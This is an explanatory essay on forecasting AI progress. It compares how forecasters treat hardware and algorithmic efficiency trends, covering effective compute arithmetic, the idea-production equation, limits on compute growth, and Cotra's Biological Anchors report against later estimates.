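# Should Forecasts of AI Treat Algorithmic Progress as Cautiously as Hardware Progress?

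## What a compute-based forecast multiplies, and what caution means in it

Compute-based forecasting estimates when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. It is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Training with more compute has fairly consistently produced better models. A forecaster can therefore estimate how much compute a future ability would take and project when a developer will have that much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report is the best-known early forecast of this kind.

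Algorithms also improve, and a better algorithm reaches the same ability with fewer operations. So most compute-based forecasts multiply two trends: how much compute is available, and how efficiently algorithms use it. Many forecasters expect the hardware trend to slow, but they disagree about whether the algorithmic trend will too. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but some comes from using "slowing" and "caution" imprecisely, and the arithmetic clears up much of that confusion.

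### Physical compute

A developer can raise training compute by using more chips, using faster chips, or running them for longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, fitted a trend to each of these for the largest training runs since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69x a year, performance per chip 1.41x and training time 1.53x. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.6x a year. The direct estimate of compute growth is 4.2x a year, and Epoch attributes the difference to different models missing data for different variables.

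The same growth can also be split into growth in spending and growth in the compute each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of such estimates, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and training costs are growing 3.5x a year. Hardware price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar of chips buys, has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which is close to 5, though the periods differ and the match is partly luck. This version doesn't need a separate factor for longer training runs, because training costs already include them.

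"Hardware progress will slow" can therefore mean that chip price-performance will improve more slowly or that total training compute will grow more slowly. If chips stopped getting better value tomorrow but budgets kept growing 3.5x a year, training compute would still grow 3.5x a year. If budgets froze and chips kept improving, compute would grow 1.49x a year. A forecast of slower price-performance gains is thus of little use for predicting total compute without a forecast of spending.

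Compute growth can also slow while chips keep improving at the same rate. Training runs cannot keep getting longer forever, and Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, compute growth could slow after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips. Removing training time from the three-way split above reduces 3.6x to 2.4x.

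Price-performance has improved unevenly. Epoch AI finds that it was nearly flat through mid-2024, when anyone checking would have reported a stall, and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### Effective compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If this year's methods match last year's best model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. The word "algorithmic" is loose, because better training data also reduces the compute a developer needs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data may account for most of the measured gain.

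On a graph with training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, more compute moves a model up the curve, while a better method shifts the whole curve to the left. If the old method would have needed ten times the compute to match the new one, the innovation has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the total gain since a chosen base year.

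Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, gave an early worked example. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this the more speculative part of their work. It is speculative because it applies an efficiency gain measured on one image-recognition task to compute growth measured across whichever systems were largest.

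Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency also assumes that an innovation gives the same gain at every scale, so that one worth 10x in a small training run is worth 10x in a huge one. Where the gain grows with scale, compute and algorithms are not separate factors, and some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs.

### Converting and adding growth rates

Different authors report the same kind of growth as yearly factors, doubling times or orders of magnitude. Halving times are common for algorithms, since the natural measurement is how fast the compute requirement falls. If the requirement halves every H months, efficiency grows each year by a factor of

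2^(12/H)

Hernandez and Brown report a halving time of 16 months, which gives 2^0.75, or about 1.7x a year. Their headline result, a 44-fold reduction over seven years, gives the same rate, since the seventh root of 44 is also about 1.7.

| Yearly factor | Doubling or halving time | Orders of magnitude a year | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49x | 21 months | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 2x | 12 months | 0.30 | 0.69 |
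| 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 1.10 |
| 4x | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| 12x | 3.3 months | 1.08 | 2.48 |

The last two columns are the useful ones because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Compute at 4x and efficiency at 3x give 12x, and in the right-hand column 1.39 plus 1.10 gives 2.48, after rounding. People also use these logarithms to calculate what share of progress is "due to" algorithms. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a post on the Alignment Forum, combines 6.3x a year from software with 4.5x from compute and gives software a 55% share, which is the logarithm of 6.3 divided by the sum of the two logarithms. The same calculation on the AlexNet figures gives algorithms about 20%. The tasks and methods differ too much for the two shares to show a trend.

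"Half as fast" also refers to growth on a logarithmic scale. Half as fast as 4x a year is 2x a year, because two years at 2x produce the same growth as one year at 4x. Half as fast as 3x a year is about 1.7x. Halving the percentage instead would turn 4x, which is 300% growth, into 2.5x, which is 150% growth.

### What a cautious forecaster might change

The word "conservative" does little to clarify what caution means here. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary of Cotra's report, Karnofsky follows the forecasters' convention of calling an estimate "aggressive" if it puts transformative AI sooner and "conservative" if it puts it later. He admits that he intuitively prefers to err on the conservative side. That is sensible for someone wary of hype, but someone who has to get safeguards ready in time has reason to err toward earlier dates.

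In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gives the example of a toll bridge, for which a conservative revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineer plans for ten times as much, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay that quotes the passage, objects that "conservative" is used to mean both "sounds normal" and "robust to uncertainty". A forecaster who expects slower algorithmic progress is making a claim about dates, and whether that claim is prudent depends on how harmful it would be to predict dates that are too early or too late.

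A forecaster can slow the algorithmic trend in three ways, two of which are included in a model that Epoch AI released in 2023. For each simulated year, the model multiplies investment, FLOP per dollar and an algorithmic multiplier. Transformative AI counts as achievable once the product exceeds an estimated requirement. The model repeats this simulation many times with randomly drawn settings.

Marking down means forecasting a rate below the measured trend. Epoch's measured rate came from computer vision and might not carry over to far more capable systems, so Epoch multiplied it by an adjustment factor from an internal poll. In the published specification, the factor's median is about two thirds, which turns 3.5x a year into roughly 2.3x. About one draw in five is above 1, so the adjustment lowers the forecast on balance but allows for faster progress than the vision trend.

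A ceiling, or taper, limits how far a trend can run without changing its current rate. The median draw in the same model allows about five orders of magnitude of algorithmic improvement in total. Growth barely slows until efficiency is within a factor of ten of that limit, which at median settings would take about fourteen years from 2022. Such a ceiling therefore has very little effect on the model's median date, which was 2029, though it can shift the late tail considerably. A markdown slows growth from the first year. Epoch also capped spending as a share of gross world product, after which budgets grow only as fast as the world economy.

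Algorithmic progress in that model does not depend on compute, so efficiency keeps growing as before even if spending hits its cap. The model therefore omits coupling, in which slower compute growth causes slower algorithmic progress. Epoch AI acknowledged the omission and contrasted its extrapolation with models that represent the economic processes behind the trends. Two such models are Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's later GATE. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes both as deriving software efficiency from the inputs to research and then multiplying it by training compute.

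An example with round numbers shows how much the choice affects a forecast. Suppose compute grows 4x a year and efficiency 3x, which is not far from published estimates, so effective compute grows 12x a year. Now suppose compute growth falls to 2x.

| Treatment of algorithms | Effective compute if compute stays at 4x | Effective compute if compute slows to 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, at 3x | 12x | 6x |
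| Marked down to half the logarithmic rate | 6.9x | 3.5x |
| Fully coupled to compute | 12x | 3.5x |

If algorithmic progress is independent of compute growth, the slowdown halves the yearly growth in effective compute, from 12x to 6x. If the two are coupled, efficiency growth also falls, from 3x to 1.7x a year, and the total drops to about 3.5x. A thousandfold gain in effective compute takes 2.8 years at 12x, 3.9 years at 6x and 5.6 years at 3.5x.

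Marking down and coupling give the same answer in the right-hand column, which is one reason people confuse them. They give different answers when compute growth does not slow. The forecaster who marks down still expects 6.9x, while the one who believes in coupling returns to 12x. If compute growth rose to 8x, the believer in coupling would also expect efficiency growth to rise, to about 5.2x. Evidence that past measurements exaggerated algorithmic progress supports the markdown but has no direct bearing on coupling. Coupling is more plausible if there is evidence that researchers need ever larger experiments to find improvements, even if the measured trend is perfectly accurate.

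### The idea-production equation

The case for coupling needs some account of where algorithmic improvements come from. The usual one is an equation from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of growth. In words, the improvement that researchers make in a year depends on how much goes into the research and on how far the algorithms have already come. The main inputs are labour and experimental compute, meaning compute for research runs and tests as opposed to the final training run of a released model. In symbols:

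dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ, where R = E^(1−α) × L^α

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is its rate of improvement. R is total research input, which combines experimental compute E and labour L, with weight α on labour. The exponent λ measures how strongly results respond to inputs. It is below 1 if doubling the inputs yields less than double the results, as when two teams work on the same idea. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find ideas.

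Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which varies with R^λ / A^β. When β is positive, every gain in efficiency makes the next proportional gain more expensive. If research inputs stopped growing, even at a very high level, efficiency would still improve but by a smaller percentage each year. Growth holds steady only when the top of that fraction rises as fast as the bottom, which happens when

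growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

with both growth rates in logarithms. So the pace of algorithmic progress follows the *growth* of research inputs. A developer with an enormous but constant research budget would see its pace fade.

Cunningham and colleagues very tentatively estimate that the ratio λ/β is about 1. They assume that efficiency triples each year, and find that research staff and experimental compute have each also been growing about threefold a year. They also count the compute that runs AI systems as research assistants as an input, but found no data on spending for it. At a ratio of 1, any slowdown in the growth of total research input slows the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the same amount.

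How much a *compute* slowdown slows algorithmic progress depends on α. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) leave labour out of their main model, which amounts to setting α to zero. Halving compute growth then halves algorithmic growth, as in the bottom row of the table, and they derive a matching slowdown in capability. They say the assumption is contestable and that they chose it partly for simplicity. If labour and compute instead have equal weight and had been growing at the same rate, and only compute slows, efficiency growth falls from 3x to about 2.3x. Effective compute then grows 4.6x a year, roughly midway between the coupled and independent cases.

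That middle case requires hiring to continue at full speed while compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues think labour and compute growth could plausibly slow together, and they show in an appendix that the full effect would then return. AI systems that can do research would counteract the slowdown in labour growth by adding to L without anyone being hired.

Algorithmic progress also takes time to settle at the pace given by the steady-growth formula. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this convergence on the order of months while inputs grow at their current rate, and slightly longer in a slowdown. For the fully coupled case above, with λ at 1 and research inputs slowing from 3x to 1.7x a year, the equation implies that half the drop in algorithmic growth occurs within about nine months. A smaller λ lengthens the delay. For the first few months of a compute slowdown, coupled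 and independent algorithms would therefore improve at much the same pace.

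## Why hardware is expected to slow, and which reasons apply to algorithms

Training compute for frontier models is still growing about 5x a year, so the argument that it will slow is mostly that this rate would be hard to sustain for another five or ten years. Forecasters cite limits from physics, electricity, memory chips, borrowing and construction schedules. These limits affect different parts of compute growth, and only some have a counterpart in algorithm research.

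### How fast compute is growing now

Growth figures for AI hardware range from about 1.5x to 4x a year, largely because they measure different things. The supercomputer row below comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the other rows come from Epoch AI.

| What is growing | Factor a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 |
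| Computing power of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5x | 2019 to 2025 |
| Computing power of the largest single data center | 3.3x | since August 2024 |
| Electrical capacity of the largest single data center | 2.3x | since mid-2024 |
| Performance per dollar of the AI chips bought | 1.49x | 2023 to 2025 |
| Capital spending of five large cloud companies | 1.7x | 2023 to early 2026 |
| Compute spending at Anthropic and at OpenAI | 4x and 3x | as of November 2026 |

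Chip sales are the closest measure of the world's supply of new compute. Their growth slowed after 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush of orders and sales grew roughly 6x by Epoch AI's estimate. There are signs of further slowing since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The largest data centers have grown faster than the total. The computing power of the largest one rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to an estimated 1.1 million at Colossus 2 in mid-2026. Epoch AI expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027, and a return to trend around the start of 2028. The trend is uncertain. When Epoch varied the data to reflect measurement error, the fitted growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x.

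Training compute is growing 5x a year, while the supply of chips is growing 2.5x. A developer can keep this up for a while by buying a larger share of the world's chips, using more of its own chips for training, or training for longer. All three have limits. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so even taking all of it would give them only three to five times as much. If their compute grew 4x a year and the world's grew 2.5x, they would be using all of it in about three years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the total supply, even with unlimited money.

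### Physics and price-performance

Transistors cannot shrink forever, because their smallest features are already only a few dozen atoms across. Computation also requires a minimum amount of energy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts over 15 million H100-equivalents drawing over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts each. An H100 performs just under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so each operation takes about a third of a trillionth of a joule. Landauer's limit, the thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit, is about a hundred million times lower at room temperature. Much of that gap cannot be closed, because one operation erases many bits and reliable transistors need a wide margin above the minimum. Still, thermodynamics is unlikely to stop compute growth this decade.

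Moving data between chips is a nearer problem. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and once a run passes a certain size, they spend more of their time waiting. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that training runs at the time were about 100x below that size, which they would reach in under three years at 5x annual growth. The H100 hits this limit at a smaller scale than its predecessor, the A100, because its arithmetic sped up more than its memory and connections did. Better interconnects would raise the limit. A more efficient optimizer (the procedure that updates a model during training) might also raise it, so algorithmic progress could ease this hardware constraint.

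Price-performance shows no sign of stalling. Epoch AI estimates that it improves by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and the following year's gain was 91%. Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, which is also 49% a year over nine years. This suggests that the 91% jump came from the arrival of a new chip generation and not from a lasting acceleration. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave an older, lower Epoch estimate, though the methods may not be comparable.

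Part of a chip's price is the seller's profit margin. Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average chip purchase, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners while most other buyers also pay Nvidia's margin. If those margins shrank, compute would get cheaper for a while even if transistors didn't improve.

### Electricity, memory and packaging

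By November 2026 the largest data center by power, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. This implies that computation per watt at the largest sites grows about 1.4x a year, so a power shortage would slow the growth of compute less than it would slow construction.

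Announced projects are a poor guide to future supply. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of the proposed data centers above 100 megawatts, and that half of those will reach their planned capacity. Only a quarter of the planned power would then be in use. But the power demand of newly announced giant sites doubled between 2024 and 2025, so supply would still grow if that fraction stayed constant.

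AI chip supply depends on logic dies to do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers consumed over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. AI companies could still take more logic production from phones and laptops, but growth in packaging and memory has to come from new factories because there are almost no other buyers left to displace.

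Those suppliers have been expanding quickly. Packaging capacity grew about 2.6x in 2024 and 1.9x in 2025, based on the midpoints of the industry estimates that Epoch uses. Packaging was the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Epoch AI found that memory has since taken a growing share of component spending, reaching 63% at the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Supply can still jump despite these shortages. The computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

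### The money available

Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has been growing 23%. Epoch AI projects that the five companies' combined spending will exceed their combined cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though on current trends Microsoft would not reach that point until 2028. All five remain profitable, but after that point they would need to use savings, borrow or issue shares to keep increasing their spending. Amazon is already close, with free cash flow of $1.2 billion over the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026).

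So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a data center program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google TPUs, which Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, promised to absorb part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and asked for 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion.

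Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but the evidence comes from one borrower whose revenue grew about fivefold in five months, with suppliers carrying much of the risk. The Information already describes capital as the primary bottleneck, in its introduction to a panel of executives from three companies that sell computing capacity.

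Analysts expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives a consensus forecast of $777 billion in spending by large cloud companies in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and little more than that in 2030. The supply of new compute would then soon grow only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.5x a year. But analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending. They raised their 2026 forecast from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Continued growth of 70% a year, however, would bring spending to $6.5 trillion in 2030, which is also hard to believe.

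### Lead times that lengthen with scale

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Edelman and Ho, 2025) combines the financial and physical limits into a single argument. It starts from the premise that scaling compute a thousandfold would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Investors therefore prefer to scale up by perhaps tenfold, release the resulting products and see what they earn before deciding whether to continue.

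How fast they can repeat this depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a project to deploying the resulting model. Larger projects have longer lead times because they need things that take longer to build.

| Investment in compute | What the developer must do | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
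| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. They apply this to OpenAI, which they thought had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, its compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035 and reduce average growth over the decade from 2.2x to about 1.5x a year.

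These numbers are rough. Going from $15 billion to a trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so adding a year for each step would move 2030 only to about 2032. The rest of the delay comes from how the calculation accumulates delays. Elsewhere in the essay, Edelman and Ho put the added delay at eight months per tenfold increase and say that four is plausible.

The argument that hardware growth will slow applies to a developer's total compute. Edelman and Ho think training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of that compute. That would leave less for experiments, so the slowdown might affect algorithm research before it affected the size of training runs.

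The argument fails if investors can judge returns without waiting for deployment, or if builders get faster. Edelman and Ho discuss both possibilities, and note that xAI built the first Colossus data center in 122 days. Some evidence for each has appeared since. On investors, Anthropic's lenders committed most of their money before the company's revenue rose sharply. On building speed, Epoch AI (2025) reported that builders can finish gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less, and Quartz (2026) reported that xAI was aiming to build Colossus 2 in twelve months. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but in mid-2026 Epoch projected that it would hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

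OpenAI's compute spending is also growing 3x a year on Epoch's latest estimate, faster than the rate Edelman and Ho extrapolated from. But their argument has not yet been tested at the scale where they expect the longest delays. Those begin at around $300 billion in their table, and Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute in late 2026.

### The slowdown that CSET expected in 2022

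Predictions of an imminent compute slowdown date back to at least 2022. In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that growth in training compute could not continue for long and that a slowdown "may have already begun". They cited the cost of training, the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. They illustrated how steep the trend was by extending it to the end of 2025, when a single model would need every GPU in every data center for three years.

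They were right about that particular trend, which OpenAI researchers had first measured in 2018. Developers were already falling behind it. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a forum post written after GPT-3's release, calculated that keeping up would take an experiment about 100 times the size of GPT-3.

However, training compute kept growing much faster than chips improved. Epoch AI later estimated the growth at 4–5x a year. The CSET report cites a 600,000-fold increase between a well-known 2012 model and one of the largest models of 2020, or about 5.3x a year on average. Anyone who read the report as a forecast of near-stagnation would have been badly wrong for at least four years.

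The obstacles were real, but companies overcame them by spending more. The chip supply surged in 2023, and capital spending by large cloud companies rose from $159 billion in 2022 to $416 billion in 2025. Epoch AI, in an analysis that cites Lohn and Musser, agreed that compute cannot outpace Moore's law by a wide margin for many years, but knowing that a trend must end is of very little help in predicting when.

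Today's warnings of a hardware slowdown still deserve to be taken seriously, because spending has less room to grow. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026. Another tenfold increase in spending would be much larger relative to the economy than the one after 2022.

### Which of these limits reach algorithms

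Most of the limits above do not directly apply to algorithms. A training method that needs half the compute does not require smaller transistors or a new power plant, and a developer can use it in the next training run. Hardware limits can still slow algorithmic progress by restricting the compute available for experiments. How much that matters depends partly on whether researchers need large runs to demonstrate the most important advances. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats this as a central question.

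A funding slump could slow both hardware and algorithms, even if algorithm research needed very little compute, because the same investors pay for chips, researchers and experiments. A memory shortage would not reduce funding, and a developer that could not buy chips might hire more researchers instead. So a forecaster who expects compute to slow needs to say why, because the cause affects algorithmic progress.

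Data supply also matters for both hardware and algorithms, since larger training runs generally need more data and better data is one source of efficiency gains. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that compute growth will slow at the end of the decade and that developers will also reach the limits of the supply of natural text. If good data became scarce, efficiency gains could shrink even with plenty of chips.

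Diminishing returns are the most common reason for caution about algorithms. *When will we spend enough to train transformative AI*, another forum post, argues that deep learning had many easy early discoveries, such as the Adam optimizer, and that most came before 2018. It also predicted that growth in computing power would soon slow substantially.

Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, asks how many times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The answer is roughly the ratio λ/β in the idea-production equation, so the measured trend already includes diminishing returns. Diminishing returns would slow the trend further only if research inputs grew more slowly than before, or if ideas became harder to find at a faster rate.

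### Estimated ceilings on software efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency must have a maximum, because training a capable model always takes some computation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) is one of the few attempts to estimate that maximum. Davidson and Houlden assume that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains remain once AI systems can automate AI research. The low end, a millionfold improvement, is still more than the roughly five orders of magnitude that Epoch's 2023 model typically allowed from 2022 onward.

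The paper describes these 6 to 16 orders of magnitude as 6 to 16 years' worth of AI progress, because effective compute has recently grown about 10x a year. Algorithmic progress alone, at 3x a year, would take about 13 years to cover 6 orders of magnitude and about 34 years to cover 16. A ceiling that high would have little effect on a forecast for the 2030s unless automated research made progress much faster, which is the scenario the paper models.

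Davidson and Houlden say that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. They call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that its specific numbers deserve little faith. In an online discussion of the paper, someone who appears to be one of them agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model assumes, and added that a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate. This suggests that little work has gone into the question.

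The paper's results also depend a good deal on the choice of ceiling. The model gives roughly a 20% chance that ten or more years of progress would happen in one year or less. The paper draws the ceiling from a log-uniform distribution, so in about half of the simulations it falls below ten orders of magnitude, which rules out ten years of progress at any speed.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* predicts that progress from software, chip technology and chip production will eventually level off as each approaches its limits. It also notes that progress could slow long before then because of diminishing returns or regulation. For a forecast that ends in 2030 or 2035, this earlier slowing matters far more than the limits themselves.

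## The case for marking down the measured algorithmic trend

A forecaster may also be cautious because the measured trend might be wrong, or might not carry over to much more capable AI. Ajeya Cotra made that argument in her 2020 Biological Anchors report. She took the best measurement of algorithmic progress she knew of and forecast roughly half that rate. Later estimates were well above even the measurement, and most of the error in her forecast came from the measurement rather than from her caution.

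### How Biological Anchors works

Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety work, asked Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Scott Alexander notes in his review, *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*, that the foundation calls the result informal. Cotra took up the narrower question of when a developer could afford the compute to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution.

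She first estimated how much training compute such a model would need with 2020 methods. She used the human brain as a guide and considered six hypotheses, or anchors. The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

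The other three assume a neural network that performs about as many operations per second as a brain. They differ in how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it, which ranges from about a second to about 30 years.

| Anchor | Compute needed with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Time for the requirement to halve | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
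| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100x |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 15% | 3 years | 100x |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000x |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000x |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 20% | 2 years | 10,000x |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000x |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six estimates were far too low. The last two columns show her forecast of algorithmic progress. She expected faster and longer-lasting gains where the 2020 requirement was larger, since a method that needs an enormous amount of compute leaves more room for improvement.

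Cotra then forecast how much compute a developer could afford, using the price of compute and the willingness to spend on it. She modelled these two trends and algorithmic progress as logistic curves, which grow exponentially at first and then level off. She assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy about 1.3 times as much each year as the year before. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a forum series that examines her hardware assumptions, these gains would level off after six orders of magnitude, half as many as in the previous 60 years.

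The same series divides a possible 144-fold fall in prices over about 20 years into three factors. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from chips getting cheaper as designs stabilised, for example because manufacturers could spread research costs over longer production runs. Cheaper chips would therefore partly offset slower technical progress.

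Cotra expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's assumptions together gave a 47% chance of affordable transformative AI before 2050 and a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### Hernandez and Brown's measurement, and why Cotra went slower

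Cotra's main source on algorithms was the study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers, each among the best of its time, and counted the training operations each one needed to match the accuracy AlexNet had reached in 2012. The 44-fold reduction is for EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, and the 16-month halving time, or 1.7x a year, comes from a curve through all six points.

This design makes the models easy to compare, because they all have to reach the same performance on the same task and only the compute varies. But it covers only one task, and that level of performance was seven years old by the end of the period studied. Hernandez and Brown also reported faster gains for some Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and for some reinforcement-learning systems.

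Their other comparison came from outside machine learning. Between 1996 and 2017, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months. Katja Grace's older study of six domains, which Cotra knew only from a colleague's summary, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra gave three reasons to expect slower progress towards a transformative model than in image classification. Image classification has a simple benchmark that many researchers can work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could only improve substitutes and hope that the gains carried over. Such a model might also have to combine several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and motor control.

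To illustrate the third reason, suppose a system needs equal amounts of compute for vision and motor control, and the vision requirement halves every year while the motor control requirement halves every three years. After six years, vision needs 64 times less compute, but the whole system needs only about 7.5 times less, because motor control now accounts for nearly all of the compute. Measuring progress on vision alone would greatly exaggerate the overall gain.

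That argument is sound if the abilities improve separately, but weaker if one general method improves them all. The Transformer, for example, has since spread from language to images and much else. The benchmark argument is also less convincing because researchers in 2019 were mostly competing for the highest accuracy, and few had reason to care how little compute they needed to match AlexNet. So it isn't clear that they were directly optimising what Hernandez and Brown measured.

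There were also arguments for assuming faster progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, pointed out that compute savings on existing benchmarks leave out entirely new abilities. He also thought a halving time of 2.5 years described ordinary incremental progress and left out the important ideas that arrive about once a decade. Cotra had also distinguished incremental progress from breakthroughs, but her main data were about incremental progress.

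Of the model's four main components, she said this was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about", and she expected many readers to change her numbers.

She was more cautious about algorithms than about hardware. She put a ceiling on both trends, but her hardware price forecast stayed roughly in line with the recent trend, according to Epoch AI, while she lengthened the algorithmic halving time from 16 months to between 2 and 3 years for most anchors. The difference is defensible because hardware prices had a much longer record. But having less evidence about the algorithmic trend is a reason to be less certain about it, and doesn't by itself justify expecting slower progress.

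### The forecast against later estimates

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in which AI systems help with AI research. Davidson tracks the share of tasks that AI can perform, and each increase in that share speeds up work on hardware and software. In his central case, going from 20% of tasks to all of them takes a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. Davidson used the model to forecast full automation around 2040.

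Davidson's algorithmic rate was also low, but he derived it differently. He assumed that research inputs would grow a little under 20% a year until society recognized AI's potential, and that each doubling of inputs would produce 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Together these assumptions give about 1.25x a year. The rate was too low mainly because he assumed inputs would grow too slowly. Inputs would have to grow 2.4x a year, at the same rate of return, to reproduce the 3x a year that Epoch AI later reported.

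In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) extends the comparison to Cotra. Davidson and Cotra had forecast spending and price-performance fairly well, but had left out growth in the length of training runs. The largest gap was in algorithmic efficiency, which they had expected to grow about 1.3x a year, while Crox's figure was 3.0x. Alexander reports that they forecast total effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, compared with the 10.7x found.

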